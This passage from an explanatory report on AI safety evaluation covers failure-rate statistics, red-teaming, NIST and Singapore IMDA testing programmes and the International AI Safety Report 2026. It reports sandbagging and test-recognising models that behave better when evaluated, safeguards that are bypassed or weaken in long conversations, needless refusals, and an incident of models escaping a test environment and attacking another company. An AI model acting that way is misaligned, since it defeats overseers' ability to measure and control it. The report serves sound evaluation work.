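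(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

A chatbot that passes 1,000 test prompts without a failure could still fail about 0.3 per cent of the time, or 3,000 times per million conversations if each conversation is like one test prompt. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of prompts. To lower it to one in a million, the company would need about three million prompts without a failure.

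Even the 0.3 per cent limit holds only if the prompts resemble real use, and it is an average over all subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns suicide, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will include about one on that subject. The company could instead write 1,000 realistic prompts about suicide. If the chatbot handled them all well, the limit would apply to that subject alone. A million conversations would include about 1,000 on suicide, of which no more than about three should go wrong. This test would give much better evidence about suicide but none about other dangers.

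Grading matters too. If the graders overlook one failure in five, the limit rises from 0.3 to nearly 0.4 per cent.

In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical method for estimating how well a model would do on questions beyond those in a benchmark. The method also estimates how hard each question is. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. The method can't correct for a benchmark whose questions are unlike anything users ask.

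### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

A benchmark called "medical safety" might instead measure skill at multiple-choice exams. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A 2025 systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks found widespread gaps of this kind, according to the data-labelling company Kili Technology.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends stating the exact claim before judging the evidence for it. If a company claims only that its chatbot correctly answered 480 of 500 questions about drug doses, it needs little evidence beyond the test itself. If the company claims that the chatbot is safe for patients, it also has to show that patients ask similar questions, describe their situation as fully as the test does, and understand the answers.

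The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives evidence that this difference matters. It cites a medical study that examined more than 300,000 interactions and found that some responses in real use were clinically unsafe or ambiguous, even though the models had strong benchmark scores. The report also warns that models can sometimes use shortcuts to pick the right answer in multiple-choice tests, which inflates their scores.

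Old benchmarks can also lose value because their questions were in a model's training data, or because the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. NIST's new testing platform addresses the first problem by keeping its test data secret. It will initially cover models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

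### Experts, users and monitoring

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, can find problems that nobody included in a question bank. People can still sometimes get around a model's safeguards, and a good red team may find these weaknesses before a criminal does. But if experts succeed in 30 of 200 attempts, that doesn't mean 15 per cent of ordinary users will get a harmful answer.

A red team's failure to find flaws is also weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Teams with little time or access often miss flaws.

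Trials with users measure what happens when people and the system work together. The British medical experiment showed why they are necessary, since chatbots that could name the right illness by themselves did not help people name it. One kind of trial, the uplift study, compares people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. It can test, for example, whether a chatbot helps beginners do laboratory work. But researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they must choose a safer task and argue that it is similar enough. On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

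Monitoring after release is the only one of the four methods that uses the real mix of users and requests, but it comes last, when a failure can already hurt someone. It also counts only failures that somebody notices, and a user who believes a false answer won't report it.

These methods can give different results for the same product. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) tested three chatbot applications with fixed questions, red-teaming and field tests in which people used them for realistic tasks. The travel planner was supposed to stick to facts, the television guide to avoid spoilers, and the meal planner to respect dietary needs. Scores run up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

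| Application | Fixed questions | Red-teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within each row. The travel planner looked much safer when tested with fixed questions than with the other methods, and the meal planner looked much worse. The question sets had only three to eight prompts, so the pilot can't show which method was right. Each application's overall score is the highest of its three results, so at least a good result on one test can't offset a bad one on another.

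In 111 of 741 initial judgements (15 per cent), even human annotators couldn't decide whether an application's answer had broken its rules.

### Languages, long conversations and updates

A safety test result in English may not hold in other languages. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards can fail in languages that were rare in a model's training data. After a red-teaming event, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026) made a similar preliminary observation about protections against data leaks. Singapore and Japan had already jointly tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*.

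An overall test can easily miss such a weakness. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's users write in Tamil, a representative sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about 20 in Tamil. Even if the chatbot passes all 20, its true failure rate in Tamil could still be 14 per cent. The company would need a separate Tamil test, with graders who speak the language.

Long conversations cause a different statistical problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, but many question banks send one prompt at a time. A tester could simulate ten conversations of 100 messages each and collect 1,000 replies. Those replies are not independent, though, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.1, the test is worth only about

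1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 92

independent replies. With no failures, the limit on the failure rate is then roughly 3 per cent instead of 0.3. It would be better to simulate many more conversations, even if each were shorter, but a company worried about what happens after months of use can't shorten them much.

Updating a model can make earlier test results out of date. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and reran only its usual benchmarks could therefore miss the change. It would also have to test for agreement with false beliefs, because extra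 warmth might plausibly cause it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart. In experiments, some models have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. A test of dangerous abilities could therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

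A model could also look better behaved than it is. Suppose an invented chatbot gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of test prompts, only 100 of 1,000 prompts will reveal its usual behaviour. The chance of a clean result is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A chatbot that fails in 10,000 of every million conversations would get a perfect test result more than a third of the time. Adding more prompts of the same kind would improve the test only slowly, because the chatbot would recognise most of those as tests too. It would help more to make the tests more realistic and to compare their results with monitoring data collected after release.

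### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A company can reduce harmful answers by making its model refuse more often, but then the model also turns away more people with harmless questions. A question about an overdose might come from someone planning self-harm or from a parent who has just found an open medicine bottle.

Suppose two models each receive 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones:

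| Model | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 (1%) | 75 (15%) |
| Permissive | 75 (15%) | 5 (1%) |

Each model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000, so both would get the same overall safety score, 92 per cent. A score that counted only harmful answers would rank the cautious model higher but would not measure how its caution makes it less useful to users.

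If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, among a million requests the cautious model gives 10 harmful answers and refuses about 150,000 harmless requests. The permissive model gives 150 harmful answers and refuses about 10,000 harmless requests. Avoiding 140 harmful answers could justify about 140,000 extra refusals if those answers would help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they contained only mild insults. The test can measure both error rates, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

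China's standard sets separate limits for bad answers and needless refusals. NIST's ARIA pilot counted a violation when an application either released something it should have withheld or withheld something it should have released. A regulator using that definition would need separate totals to see which mistake a product tends to make.

### The International AI Safety Report on evidence

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

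Better tests would ease this dilemma, but the report also finds an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but computer scientists can't yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Developers also know things that governments don't, such as what went into the training data and how a model did in internal tests.

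The dilemma is less severe for some rules. A duty to report incidents produces evidence, and a government can change the duty if the reports prove useless. But a compulsory pass rate on a poor benchmark could direct companies' efforts towards the wrong problem for years. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the EU and the United States have all begun to promote measures that generate evidence, including safety evaluations, disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

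The report is a limited guide to generative AI safety. It focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out privacy, bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It also uses evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. People regained control, but the incident shows how quickly such an assessment can become dated.

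### Singapore tests the finished application

Singapore deals with the lack of a fixed task by testing the finished application, which often has one. In 2024 IMDA issued a governance framework for generative AI that covers nine subjects, including accountability, data, security, incident reporting, public benefit, and testing and assurance. The pilot and testing kit that followed focused on testing and assurance.

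The pilot began in February 2025. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The products included an airport chatbot, a fact-checker for scams and an assistant for investigating money laundering. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that 13 of the 17 participants had major difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Only five used ready-made benchmarks, mostly for general problems such as toxic content. Ten simulated unusual situations and nine used data specific to the application.

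A tool at Changi General Hospital summarises medical reports and recommends how doctors should monitor the patient. A summary could get a good general score for quality but give the wrong number of polyps from a colonoscopy, which could make it useless. The testing firm Softserve therefore compared the facts the tool extracted with an expert's version, then put those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to check the recommendation. This application test is much closer to the bank's loan test than to a general chatbot test, because it uses real records and has a correct answer.

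The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how companies test their products but not how safe those products are. The products were easier to supervise than a public chatbot. Of the 17 products, 12 served only the organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking or acting on the output. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and 14 had a language model grade at least some of the answers, usually with people checking its grades.

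IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turns this experience into voluntary guidance. It covers five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A company picks the risks that matter for its product and sets pass marks before testing. It tests the whole application first, then parts such as the filters or the document search, to find the cause of a failure. Testing the parts can also reveal hidden faults, since an application may give the right answer after retrieving the wrong document.

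The kit includes tests of whether an application keeps to its intended task. A shop's chatbot should answer a question about refunds and decline one about whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. The kit also tests separately for excessive caution. In the pilot, testers of the airport chatbot measured how many requests it refused when it should have answered.

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because an error in a poem matters less than one in a medical answer. For the most serious content, such as terrorist material, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. But its suggested minimum for a narrow topic is only 30 to 50 prompts, with more for higher risks. A system that fails none of 50 prompts could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

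The kit also repeats a statistical error from a guest article in the pilot's report. It gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. That many prompts would give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts.

Singapore's method works best for products with a narrow job. IMDA accepts that a general chatbot like ChatGPT has a more open domain, so a tester still has to choose which of its many uses to test. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) acknowledges that tailored tests are also hard to compare across products, and the institute wants shared reporting standards. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* offers a simpler option, an overall grade from A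 to E. But the user chooses how many prompts to run, so two products with an A for data leaks may have been tested with different numbers of prompts.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has concentrated on making benchmark results more reliable. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who evaluate language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them useful when an organisation lacks time, expertise or money.

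That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on the draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends defining in advance what a test measures and what it leaves out. It also recommends that evaluators who use software to grade answers compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a tester might count banned words when the concern is whether a reply would frighten a child.

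The network's guidance mostly covers capability tests, which measure what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It is therefore more useful for assessing whether a model could assist a cyberattack than whether a companion chatbot will flatter a lonely teenager.

In August 2026 NIST moved closer to Singapore's approach with another draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a shop could each test what matters to them, but a regulator comparing two general chatbots would still have to choose a common set of tests.
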